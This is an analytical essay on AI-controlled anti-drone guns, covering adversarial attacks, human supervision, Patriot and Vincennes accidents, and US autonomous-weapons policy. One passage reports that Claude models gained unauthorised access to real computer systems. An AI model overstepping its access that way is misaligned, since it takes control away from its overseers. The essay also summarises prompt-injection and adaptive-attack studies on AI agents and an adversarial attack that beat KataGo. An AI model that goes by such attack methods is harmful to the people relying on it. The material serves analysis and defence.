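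Still, the worry is fair, and it applies to more than Claude. Anthropic feared that its model would attack the wrong target and the Pentagon feared that it would refuse to attack the right one, so both were worried about behaviour that the operator can't predict. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them as it would hardware. Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Michael. This removed the contractual limits on their models but did not make the models easier to evaluate.

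The case was still pending in November 2026. On 13 October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

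The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on 20 November that the company was still a supply chain risk. Neither lawsuit required a judge to decide whether a general model can safely control a weapon.

### A superhuman program that loses to a weak one

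Better evidence on whether capable AI is hard to exploit comes from Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory. The free program KataGo plays Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for a way to beat KataGo without playing better Go.

Researchers trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. While planning its moves, the attacking program could use KataGo's network to predict the replies. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength. Letting KataGo examine far more positions before each move helped only partly. At ten million positions per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

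The attacker played badly by ordinary standards. Its main trick was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surround the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Most competent players would see the danger. A human expert on the team learned the trick and used it to beat top Go programs without a computer's help. The attacking program itself won only a few per cent of games against other strong programs that it had not trained against.

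In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to fix the weakness and trained a new attacker against each.

| Defence | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developers added examples of the trick to its training | 91% |
| Researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds | 81% |
| Researchers trained a Go program with a different type of neural network | 78% |

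The defences gave some protection against older attacks, but most of the new attacks that worked were variations on the same ring. KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular examples without learning that rings in general can be in danger. A turret that engineers retrain on each new decoy could fail in the same way.

These win rates don't apply directly to a gun, for two reasons. First, the attackers could practise for millions of games against a copy of KataGo that never changed, whereas Russia has no known copy of Sky Sentinel's software and loses a drone in each experiment on a real turret. Second, KataGo is itself narrow, so the experiments show that great skill at a task doesn't make a system hard to exploit, but they provide little evidence about whether breadth would help. A model that understood Go as people do might have noticed the ring.

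### Attacks on general models

Tests of general models have mostly used text, often instructions hidden in a web page or document that the model reads for its user. In 2025 Zou and colleagues reported on a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 succeeded, or about 3.3%. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 29% in ten attempts and 97% in 100. More capable models were not much more resistant than weaker ones.

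Defences have fared badly against attackers who adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested new attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported near-zero attack success rates. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The original tests had mostly used attacks that weren't designed to beat the specific defence, and a turret's maker would probably test the turret the same way before a war.

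Other results are more encouraging. Howe and colleagues found that larger language models were not consistently more robust without special training, but they learned more from each example of an attack. The researchers thought this might eventually give defenders the advantage. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that letting a model reason for longer often made attacks less successful, though this was not true of every kind of attack. There would be time for the extra reasoning when planning the next day's air defence, but not when a gun has six seconds to fire.

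These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so today's models may do better. None of the experiments involved a weapon, and an attacker who can type to a model has far more freedom than one who can only fly things past a camera. But an attacker would have that freedom against a weapon too if its designers gave the model written reports to read.

Models can also exceed their limits when nobody is attacking them. According to a notice posted with Amodei's statement, Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. These incidents did not involve weapons, but an engagement rule is also a limit that the software must never exceed.

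### Guarding one of two sites

A defender can be hard to predict without using AI. Suppose two sites are worth 2 and 1, and one gun can protect either perfectly but not both. If the gun always guards the more valuable site, the attacker hits the other, and the defender loses 1.

Now suppose the defender chooses at random each night, guarding the first site with probability *p*. An attack on the first site costs 2(1 − *p*) on average, and an attack on the second costs *p*. The attacker will choose whichever is larger, so the defender does best by making them equal:

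2(1 − *p*) = *p*, which gives *p* = 2/3.

The expected loss is then two-thirds wherever the attacker strikes. The defender has reduced it by a third without buying anything, and even an attacker who knows the exact odds can't do better. Police at Los Angeles airport began using this kind of mathematics in 2007, with software that randomised their vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols.

With these values, randomising helps only if the defence stops more than half of all attacks. At the 28% success rate that the Ukrainian Air Force reported for its turrets, the defender would still lose an average of 2 × 0.72 = 1.44 from an attack on the guarded first site, more than from losing the second site outright. The attacker would therefore go for the first site every night, and moving the gun away would only increase the loss. Four turrets moving together might stop 73% of attacks. They would do best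 to guard the first site about 79% of the time, which would cut the expected loss from 1 to 0.85.

Secrecy matters just as much. If the attacker always found out which site had the perfect gun that night, the defender would lose 4/3 on average under the two-thirds plan, more than by never moving the gun. If the attacker found out half the time, the average loss would be the same as never moving it. Russian decoys can film defences and detect their radars, so a defender who moves guns at random also has to hide them after the move.

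Random coverage changes where the gun is without changing what it may fire at, but a random engagement rule would change its targets. Suppose engineers tried to hide the rule's exact limits by making the gun fire at a random 10% of the objects just outside them. If 50 friendly interceptor drones a month came that close to qualifying, the gun would fire at about five of them. Commanders would have accepted those mistakes in advance, and investigators could find no reason why the gun fired at one interceptor and not another.

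Occasionally holding fire at random is easier to defend, because it never adds anything to the list of things the gun may shoot at.

A weapon could also switch at random between several image classifiers, so that an attacker who designed a pattern to fool one would often face another. But Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that attackers could beat several randomised defences by designing inputs that worked on average across the random choices.

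### Predictable to whom?

An operator wants to be able to predict what the weapon will do without the enemy being able to predict it too. *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel's 2020 report for the United Nations disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), distinguishes two kinds of predictability. A system is technically predictable if it performs as consistently in use as it did in testing. It is operationally predictable if people can anticipate its individual actions. A patrol drone that reliably finds intruders but chooses its own route is technically predictable but less operationally predictable.

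Choosing at random which site the gun covers can keep it predictable to its operator but not to the enemy. The gun performs the same way at either site, and its operator knows where it is on a given night, while the enemy knows only the odds. Similarly, an encryption method can be public as long as the key is secret.

The operator of an adaptive general model may be unable to predict what it will do, while an enemy with a copy can test it thousands of times before attacking. Michael told All-In that he had warned Anthropic that China was stealing American models and would remove their safeguards. If he is right, China could also practise attacks on the stolen models. A commercial model is even easier to practise on because anyone can pay to use it, though the military version may behave differently.

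| Design | Can the operator predict it? | Can the enemy predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, same settings for years | Yes | Yes, after enough observation |
| Fixed rule, secret settings changed often | Yes | Only until observation catches up |
| Fixed rule, random coverage | Yes, including tonight's position | The odds, but not tonight's position |
| General model that controls firing | Poorly | Partly, with a copy or a similar model |
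| General model that advises, within a fixed rule | The limits, but not all the advice | The limits, eventually |

Changing the settings helps because the enemy needs several raids to work them out. Suppose a rule has 64 possible settings, and each raid lets the enemy rule out half of those that remain. After six raids the enemy knows the setting. If the defender changes it at random after every three raids, the enemy never gets below eight possibilities. But engineers have to test all 64 settings in advance, and every one has to be safe for friendly aircraft.

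The two kinds of predictability can't be separated completely. The enemy learns something about the rule from every shot. Friendly pilots and interceptor crews also need to know where the guns are and what they will fire at, and any of them could leak it. In his 2016 report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre also warns that one flaw can make large numbers of identical weapons fail in the same way at once, in the worst case causing mass fratricide. Using different software in different turrets would reduce that risk but require more testing.

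Keeping the general model out of the firing decision looks like the best compromise. It could analyze last week's raids, suggest where to move the guns or warn that a new decoy has appeared, while a tested rule determined what the guns could shoot at. Some intelligence software already combines the two approaches. Wood and colleagues describe a Palantir product, MetaConstellation, that uses trained models to find objects in sensor data. According to Palantir, it sends alerts when conditions the user has set are met and answers questions in plain English.

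The defender could also let the model block shots, for example after it reads a flight notice. An attacker who fooled the model could then make the gun hold fire but could not make it shoot at anything new. Forged flight notices could still let a whole raid through, so the defender would need to limit how many shots the model can block in a night. If the limit is five and each blocked shot lets a drone do $1 million of damage, fooling the model costs the defender at most $5 million a night. The limit would also have to be a fixed rule, and it would stop the model from protecting a sixth friendly aircraft.

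## What does a human supervisor add?

Most anti-drone guns already have an operator who can block a shot. How much protection this gives depends on what the gun does while the operator is deciding. Some guns wait for approval, and others fire unless the operator stops them.

### Waiting for a yes, or firing without a no

The operator of the Ukrainian turret that soldiers have used against fibre-optic drones has to confirm each strike, according to the defence minister's description in Konyk (2026), *Ukraine tests AI-powered turret meant to counter fibre-optic drones at front line*. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered Khyzhak turret to counter fiber-optic drones on front line* calls the turret Khyzhak.

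Bullfrog reportedly works the same way. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose it for L-MADIS, a drone defence that is mounted on two light vehicles and has relied heavily on jamming. The first prototype contract is worth $6.2 million. TechSpot argues that the operator's approval means little when software has already selected, tracked and recommended the target.

Janes, however, calls Bullfrog "fully autonomous" with a human "on the loop", which usually means the person can stop the gun but doesn't have to approve each shot. Both descriptions could be right if the gun has two modes.

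Bullfrog's maker says it can target people but cannot engage them without human oversight. That leaves the supervisor's role unclear, because "oversight" could mean approving every shot or only watching. A published list of Bullfrog's modes, and of who can switch between them, would show which it means.

The two arrangements fail differently when the operator runs out of time. Suppose ten objects approach, nine hostile and one friendly, and the operator has time to judge only six, picked at random, but judges those correctly. If the gun waits for approval, it can fire at an average of 5.4 hostile drones and never fires at the friendly one. If it fires unless the operator stops it, it can fire at all nine hostile drones, but there is a 40% chance that it also fires at the friendly one.

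A supervisor's power to stop an attack is also weaker for guns than for some missiles, because a Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight but a gun operator can't stop a bullet after firing it.

### What a person can catch

An operator can use information that the engagement rule leaves out. For example, a neighbouring crew may radio that its interceptor is about to cross the river, or the operator may notice that tonight's drones are flying exactly like last night's plywood decoys. Cherevashenko, the Ukrainian Air Force's deputy commander, said that an operator orders every turret shot mainly to keep nearby units safe.

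*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) describes how the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Its crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The captain of a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, had the same radar data but did not fire, because the aircraft hadn't behaved like a combat aircraft. He avoided the mistake even though the Vincennes had the much more advanced combat system, Aegis. But the Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time, so the two crews were not under the same pressure.

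An operator's mistaken refusals can cost far more than the correct ones save. The earlier classifier produces 9.8 correct alarms and 9.9 false ones a day. Suppose an operator refuses 90% of the false alarms but also 5% of the correct ones. The refusals save about nine bursts a day, worth $900, but the operator also fails to fire at about one real drone every two days. If the gun would have hit 28% of those drones, and each does $1 million of damage, the mistakes cost about $137,000 a day.

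The operator is therefore worth having only if a false alarm does more than about $15,000 of harm on average. Shooting at a gull or a plywood decoy costs far less than that, as does losing a $2,300 interceptor. But if the gun would otherwise destroy one $20 million helicopter in every 1,000 false alarms, the harm averages $20,000 per false alarm even before counting the crew, and the operator is worth having. So the operator's main job should be to protect people and valuable aircraft. An operator who merely suspects a decoy should usually approve the shot, unless the gun has a better target.

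### The seconds left for judgement

An operator who first sees a Geran-4 when it comes within Bullfrog's 800-metre range has just under 6 seconds before it arrives. If aiming takes one second, the burst two and the bullets' flight a little over one, the operator has about a second and a half left for judgement.

Most of the operator's useful time therefore comes before the drone is in range. Suppose the camera gives a recognisable picture at 2 km. With the 2-degree view used earlier, a Shahed's wings would span about 70 pixels, enough to show its outline but probably not its markings. If the software takes one second to classify the drone, and the gun aims while the operator looks, the operator has about 22 seconds before a propeller-driven Geran-2 comes within range, or 7.6 seconds before a Geran-4 does.

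| Time the operator needs per target | Geran-2s judged before they are in range | Geran-4s judged before they are in range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 11 | 3 |
| 3 seconds | 7 | 2 |
| 5 seconds | 4 | 1 |

These decision times are assumptions, and a tired operator could be much slower. But one careful operator can roughly keep up with one gun, because if each engagement takes 5 seconds, the gun can deal with only three Geran-2s or one Geran-4 before they arrive.

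The operator becomes the bottleneck when one person supervises several guns. Four turrets could engage 12 Geran-2s, but an operator who needs 3 seconds for each could approve only seven in time. BBC News Ukraine reported that the person who approves shots in Kyiv sits dozens of kilometres away, which would make it easy to share one operator among several turrets. Nobody has said publicly whether Ukraine does this. Picking the three most dangerous of ten objects takes longer than approving three one by one, because the operator has to look at all ten, which takes 30 seconds at the same pace.

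A person who can only stop the weapon may have even less time. Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air-defence systems from public sources and found that many of the close-in weapons, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, can reportedly engage a target around six seconds after detecting it in automatic mode. They doubt that anyone can deliberate properly in that time, and they are surely right if the threat is already close. But the weapon doesn't always need to fire that quickly, so a commander could require a pause whenever a target is still far enough away.

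### Patriot crews

The most detailed evidence on supervisors comes from Patriot. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the system for more than 35 years and led the effort to improve its crews' vigilance after the 2003 accidents. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, in which Patriot cannot fire until an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator intervenes.

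Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, busier air, where objects are much easier to misidentify. The army initially told crews not to use the automatic mode. They used it anyway against Iraqi ballistic missiles in 1991, because those engagements were too fast and complex for a person to control directly. The army came out of the war very confident in the automatic mode, and then reduced both the training and the experience of its crews. In 1992, Hawley argued against relying on the mode, without success.

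His account of the F/A-18's loss gives an explanation missing from the Defense Science Board's public summary. After the Tornado accident, commanders wanted a second check before each shot, so they kept the launchers on standby while leaving Patriot in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic-missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and hit the F/A-18.

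By this account, a person approved the shot without knowing it. An extra approval step does little good if the person giving the order doesn't know which mode the weapon is in.

Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He isn't neutral, since the accidents vindicated his own warning, and two accidents aren't enough to tell how much better a well-trained crew would have done. However, he reports that similar mistakes still happened in later tests of Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script, and this evidence is harder to dismiss as hindsight.

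Bode and Watts studied failures involving four air-defence systems, including Patriot and Aegis, and concluded that human control had in some situations become "meaningless". The cases support this for the crews involved, but researchers can't use them to estimate how often supervision fails, because Bode and Watts chose systems that had already shot down the wrong aircraft. An estimate would also need the cases where an operator refused a bad shot, which rarely get into the news and which armies don't publish.

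### Automation bias in the laboratory

Experiments can compare people with and without a machine's help, which accident reports can't. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. All the students had accurate instruments in plain view, and some also had a computer that usually warned them of events they needed to respond to. The students with the computer missed about 40% of the events it failed to warn them about, while those without it missed about 3%.

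In a later experiment closer to air defence, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and gave some of them advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Their paper, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), found that people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

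If the same is true of soldiers, a short introductory course could make operators worse by giving them just enough knowledge to trust the machine. There is good reason to doubt that it is, because the participants were members of the public and nobody would die if they were wrong. Neither experiment involved trained crews during a real raid, so the percentages shouldn't be applied directly to a turret.

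### Wearing down the supervisor

An attacker who can't fool the classifier may still be able to exhaust the person supervising it. After the Patriot accidents, the general in charge of the army's air-defence school asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The attacker chooses when that minute comes and can send harmless drones night after night beforehand.

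False alarms make a rare friendly aircraft harder to notice. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues had people search pictures for particular objects. When half of the pictures contained one, people missed 7% of the objects, but when only 1% did, they missed 30%. Suppose a gun's operator sees 20 alarms in a week and two of them (10%) are friendly interceptors. If the attacker adds 180 decoys, the interceptors make up only 1%. The decoys make fratricide more likely, and the attacker doesn't need to imitate a friendly signal or know where the interceptors are.

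Operators can respond to constant alarms by approving everything or by switching the weapon off. Their choice probably depends on which mistake they fear most. In May 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark watched an Iraqi jet for an hour without firing at it. The jet hit the ship with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. US warships in the region then got looser rules for opening fire, and 14 months after the attack the Vincennes shot down the airliner.

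After the second of the 2003 accidents, the Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. An adversary who could provoke two such accidents might get the same result without damaging any launchers.

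Repeated warnings can also push a crew towards firing. In January 2020 an Iranian crew with a Tor missile system shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. An Iranian commander said the crew had been told several times that cruise missiles were on the way, had about ten seconds to decide, and couldn't reach their superiors. He had an interest in excusing his men, but his account is plausible because Iran had attacked bases housing American troops hours earlier and expected retaliation. There is no sign that anyone planted the warnings, but a few decoys on the right course could produce similar ones.

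Rest breaks reduce fatigue but require a lot of operators. If two operators swap every half hour through an eight-hour shift, one gun needs six people a day. Ukraine's roughly 200 turrets would need 1,200, not counting cover for days off. Having each operator cover several guns would require fewer people but bring back the bottleneck.

An adversary could also jam the link to a remote operator. This disables the gun if it is set to hold fire when it loses the link, and leaves it unsupervised if it is set to fire by default. A buried cable would avoid most of this problem for a fixed turret in a city.

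### Approving a time and place

One remedy is to have people decide less often. Instead of approving ten shots, a commander could check that no friendly aircraft are due over a stretch of river and clear the gun to fire there for a few minutes. Horowitz sees human judgement in Phalanx's automatic mode because a commander authorises its use and an operator chooses when to switch it on, even though nobody approves the individual shots. An article in War on the Rocks argues that a human in the loop can make the results worse for weapons that must react at superhuman speed, such as ship defences. Even Hawley accepts a high level of automation against a saturation attack, because operators who trust the machine too little can stop it from firing when it should.

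The danger is that friendly drones may enter the zone after the commander has checked it. If they stray in at random, twice an hour on average, the chance that at least one enters is 28% in a ten-minute window and about 6% in a two-minute window. Short windows are much safer, but an attacker can use decoys to make the commander open them repeatedly, and five two-minute windows carry the same total risk as one ten-minute window. The operator should therefore keep the power to stop the gun, and the display should make it obvious that the gun is live, which would have helped the officer who ordered Patriot's launchers to "ready".

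### Practising against deception

Hawley wants crews to practise on "tough cases". Before 2003, Patriot training relied too much on routine drills, and crews could pass by following the right procedure without asking whether the target made sense. The army has since added scenarios like the 2003 accidents and taught trainees to question the system's classification, but according to Hawley, as of 2017 it hadn't made the training substantially longer.

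For a drone gun, the hard cases in a test of the crew would include a friendly interceptor chasing a Geran, a raid of mostly decoys, and a false warning from headquarters. The crew should not be able to pass by refusing every shot or approving every shot.

Airports use a related method to keep baggage screeners alert, adding artificial images of weapons to the X-ray pictures. A gun crew could do the same with simulated friendly drones. If one alarm in 100 is friendly, adding ten simulated friendly drones to every 100 alarms raises the friendly share to 10%, and the software can tell the operator about each mistake immediately. The software must also prevent the gun from firing when the operator approves a simulated target, and stop the exercise when a real raid begins.

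Simulated drones seem the most promising remedy for boredom, though no one has published a trial with turret crews. An army could run one fairly cheaply by comparing the mistakes crews make with and without the simulated drones over a few months.

### Showing the machine's doubts

Operators may also do better if the display shows the software's confidence level, but only if that figure matches how often the software is right. The US Air Force program reported 90% confidence but was right about 25% of the time, so displaying its confidence would have reassured the operator about results that were mostly wrong.

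It may be more useful for a screen to show the camera picture beside the radar track and highlight what doesn't fit, such as a supposed Shahed flying at 400 km/h. Bode and Watts want operators to have sources of information beyond the system's own output. They also say operators must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, know what is happening around them, and be able to question the system's decisions.

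More information won't help a supervisor who can't absorb it in time. Aegis correctly showed the Iranian airliner climbing, but the Vincennes crew believed it was descending. Aegis had also automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to another aircraft, without the captain knowing. The navy spent seven years on research afterwards and changed the display to remove obvious sources of error. When a gun has only a few seconds to fire, its supervisor can probably take in only one warning, and "friendly drone nearby" would be a good choice.

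Software could also send the operator only the doubtful cases. If seven of ten targets are clear, the operator has three to judge, which takes 9 seconds instead of 30. But a target must count as clear only if the software is confident of both its type and its owner. Otherwise, the software would never send the operator a friendly interceptor that scores 0.99 as a drone.

Crews need to try such displays while engineers can still change them. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on how software development contributes to military accidents, quotes a US Navy review that criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on trained operators. The review followed the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. Hawley describes the same habit in the army's air-defence programmes. Most of the serious testing there comes just before formal milestones,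 when the system is nearly complete and there is rarely time or money to redesign it.

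## What do military policy and international law allow?

US policy lets a supervised gun select and shoot its own targets in local defence without the senior approval that other autonomous weapons need. The law of armed conflict allows this too, as long as people take enough care over what else the gun might hit. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and a UN conference in November 2026 ended without a commitment to write a binding one.

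### Which weapons skip the senior review

Directive 3000.09 binds only US forces. As issued in 2023, it normally requires an autonomous weapon to be approved before formal development and again before fielding, each time by two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A weapon that defends a crewed site or vehicle can skip both approvals if it meets all the US Department of Defense's conditions.

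| Condition | What it leaves out, for example |
|---|---|
| An operator supervises the weapon and can stop it | A turret that its crew leaves switched on and unattended |
| It selects and engages only materiel | A gun that also fires at the people launching the drones |
| It is for local defence | A weapon that patrols a whole region looking for drones |
| It intercepts time-critical or saturation attacks | A gun that picks out surveillance drones and shoots them down |
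| The site has personnel, or the vehicle has people on board | A gun guarding an unstaffed radio mast |

The condition on materiel protects people less than it seems to, because a gun that fires at crewed aircraft can still qualify. A helicopter is materiel, and so was the Tornado that Patriot shot down.

The exemption's condition on attacks could matter a lot at American bases, where many of the unwelcome drones may only be filming. RTTNews' *Inter-Agency Task Force Announces Guidance To Counter Drone Threats* (2026) describes guidance that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed in December 2025. The guidance lets commanders act beyond the base's fence and treats unauthorised flights as a surveillance threat even before they reach the fence. But surveillance is not an attack, so the exemption doesn't clearly cover a gun that selects such a drone by itself. This problem doesn't arise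 if an operator selects the drone.

If the directive applied in Kyiv, it would be unclear whether a weapon defending a bridge there qualified, because drivers crossing the bridge are not obviously the personnel of an installation. But the weapon doesn't have to stand at the site it defends, so a turret on the bridge might qualify by protecting a staffed power station nearby.

The exemption also depends on how the military intends to use the weapon. A commander who wanted to take an exempt gun on patrol would need specific approval first.

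The 2012 directive had a similar exemption. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, a Pentagon news article (Garamone, 2023), says the core of the policy had not changed. That is fair for ship guns, but the 2023 version did widen the exemption. The US Department of Defense originally limited it to the static defence of crewed sites and to weapons on board the crewed vehicles they protected. The 2023 version adds networked weapons located elsewhere, and a separate exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. It permits only materiel targets, which is nearly the same as the old ban on "selecting humans as targets".

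The new text also drops two safeguards. Both versions let the deputy secretary of defence waive the senior review in urgent cases, but only the 2012 clause excluded the legal review from the waiver. The 2012 exemption also required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not start selecting its own targets if it lost its link. These changes may not matter much, because another paragraph still requires a legal review of every weapon, and a weapon designed to select its own targets when jammed is no longer semi-autonomous.

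### Testing against an opponent who adapts

An exempt weapon must still be tested. The directive counts jamming, spoofing and decoys as causes of failure, so a gun that targets plywood decoys has failed by the Pentagon's own definition. The Federation of American Scientists' *weapons autonomy* quotes the original 2012 definition, which already listed enemy cyber attacks. But under the directive, officials should reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, which explicitly doesn't mean never firing.

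The US Department of Defense requires the armed services to do the following even for exempt weapons:

- Test the hardware and software in realistic conditions against an adaptive adversary, and look for behaviour that nobody expected.
- Design any AI to withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data, as they might need to when a drone like the Geran-5 appears.
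- Test later changes to make sure that they haven't weakened critical safety features.
- Watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more testing.
- Train operators in the weapon's limits, including what an enemy might do to it.

The directive's stated aim in 2012 was to "ensure" that weapons worked against adaptive adversaries. The 2023 version aims for "sufficient confidence" that they will, which is more realistic but also easier to meet. It doesn't specify a number of trials or a pass mark, and leaves an under secretary to oversee how minimum thresholds are set.

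Random trials are a poor way to find a weakness that an enemy is looking for. Suppose a gun fails against one in 200 of the ways a drone could approach. A hundred randomly chosen test flights would have a 61% chance of missing the flaw. Russia launches more than 5,000 drones a month, so if it varied their flights enough, it would almost certainly find the flaw. Testers would do better to read the engagement rule, work out which condition a drone could most easily avoid meeting, and build a drone that does so.

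Weapons exempt from the senior review avoid two useful checks. In that review, officials outside the programme must verify that the way a weapon selects targets accounts for the risk to anything other than the target. They must also review an approved weapon again if the countermeasures they expect from an enemy change substantially. A new Russian countermeasure leads to new tests of an exempt gun only if the service's own monitoring detects it.

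The monitoring may be weak. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, and three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The Pentagon office that helps teach the department's responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of those ten were at an early stage, so it can't show how well the services monitor anti-drone guns.

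### The update due in September

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. On 16 September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 directive as current policy, and the Pentagon appears not to have published a replacement by late November.

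The Pentagon may have a relevant policy that it hasn't released. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes how the department revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The doctrine anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets". Phalanx does both in its automatic mode, so the official's statement can be true only if Phalanx doesn't count as AI.

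The memorandum directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires their AI to be robust. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, even outside the intended operating conditions. This is a demanding standard for a narrow weapon, because an enemy will try to push it outside those conditions.

A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth that a hasty update could lead to deaths among allies and civilians. He added that host countries might respond by restricting American access to their bases, which would give adversaries a reason to manipulate the weapons into causing such deaths. No such case is known, but an adversary would gain much more if the US lost a base than if it lost an interceptor drone or two.

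Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for a narrower update that clarifies the definitions. In its main example, an officer selects a formation of tanks as a group, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive doesn't settle whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one. An anti-drone turret could raise the same question. If an operator selects a group of six Shaheds, and four turn away while three others join the remaining two, it is unclear whether the gun is still firing at a group the operator selected.

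### Ten-day legal reviews

A separate order, which Hegseth signed on 28 September, has already changed how anti-drone weapons get approval. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that officials must now treat delay in handling a request as an operational risk. The counter-drone task force, JIATF-401, will keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and safety measures for weapons safety reviews.

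The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which appears to reprint the Pentagon's announcement, gives more detail:

- The services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Lawyers should generally finish their review within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and share it.
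- Officials should use interim or time-limited approvals when testing supports a low or manageable risk.
- An official who refuses a request must document the reasons. If nobody acts within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office.

Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, found that the correction mostly changed lawyers' roles. The original gave a deputy general counsel for drone programmes a part in the legal and fielding reviews. The new copy removes that role and sends completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. The legal reviews now pass through the task force, which is responsible for speeding things up, but the general counsel still receives them, so they need not be weaker.

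### What a delay costs

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argues for speed. *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*, in the Hindustan Times, quotes him as saying that the United States was "caught flat-footed" by drone warfare in Ukraine. Speed can also make a weapon harder to exploit. In the earlier example, 36 extra drones got through during the 30 days engineers needed to replace a rule that Russia had learned to exploit. If approvals took up 20 of those days, skipping them would have stopped 24 of those drones.

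Whether to wait for a review depends on how often the enemy attacks. Suppose a base expects one armed drone every 100 days, each drone would do $1 million of damage, and a gun would stop 28% of them. Waiting costs an average of $2,800 a day, or $84,000 for a 30-day review. If the review has a 10% chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise have a 10% chance of destroying a $20 million helicopter, the review is worth $200,000, so the base should wait. If one armed drone came within range every night, as might happen in Kyiv, the same wait would cost $8.4 million, so the defender should install the gun and review it later.

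Sharing one review among several bases saves time, but any flaw it misses reaches all of them. Suppose a review has a 70% chance of finding a particular flaw, and five bases want the same gun. If each base does its own review without sharing the results, an average of 1.5 bases end up with the flaw. One shared review gives the same average, but there is a 30% chance that all five bases have the flaw, and an enemy who learned to exploit it at one base could do so at the others. Two independent reviews with shared results would cut that chance to 9%, with less than half the work of five reviews.

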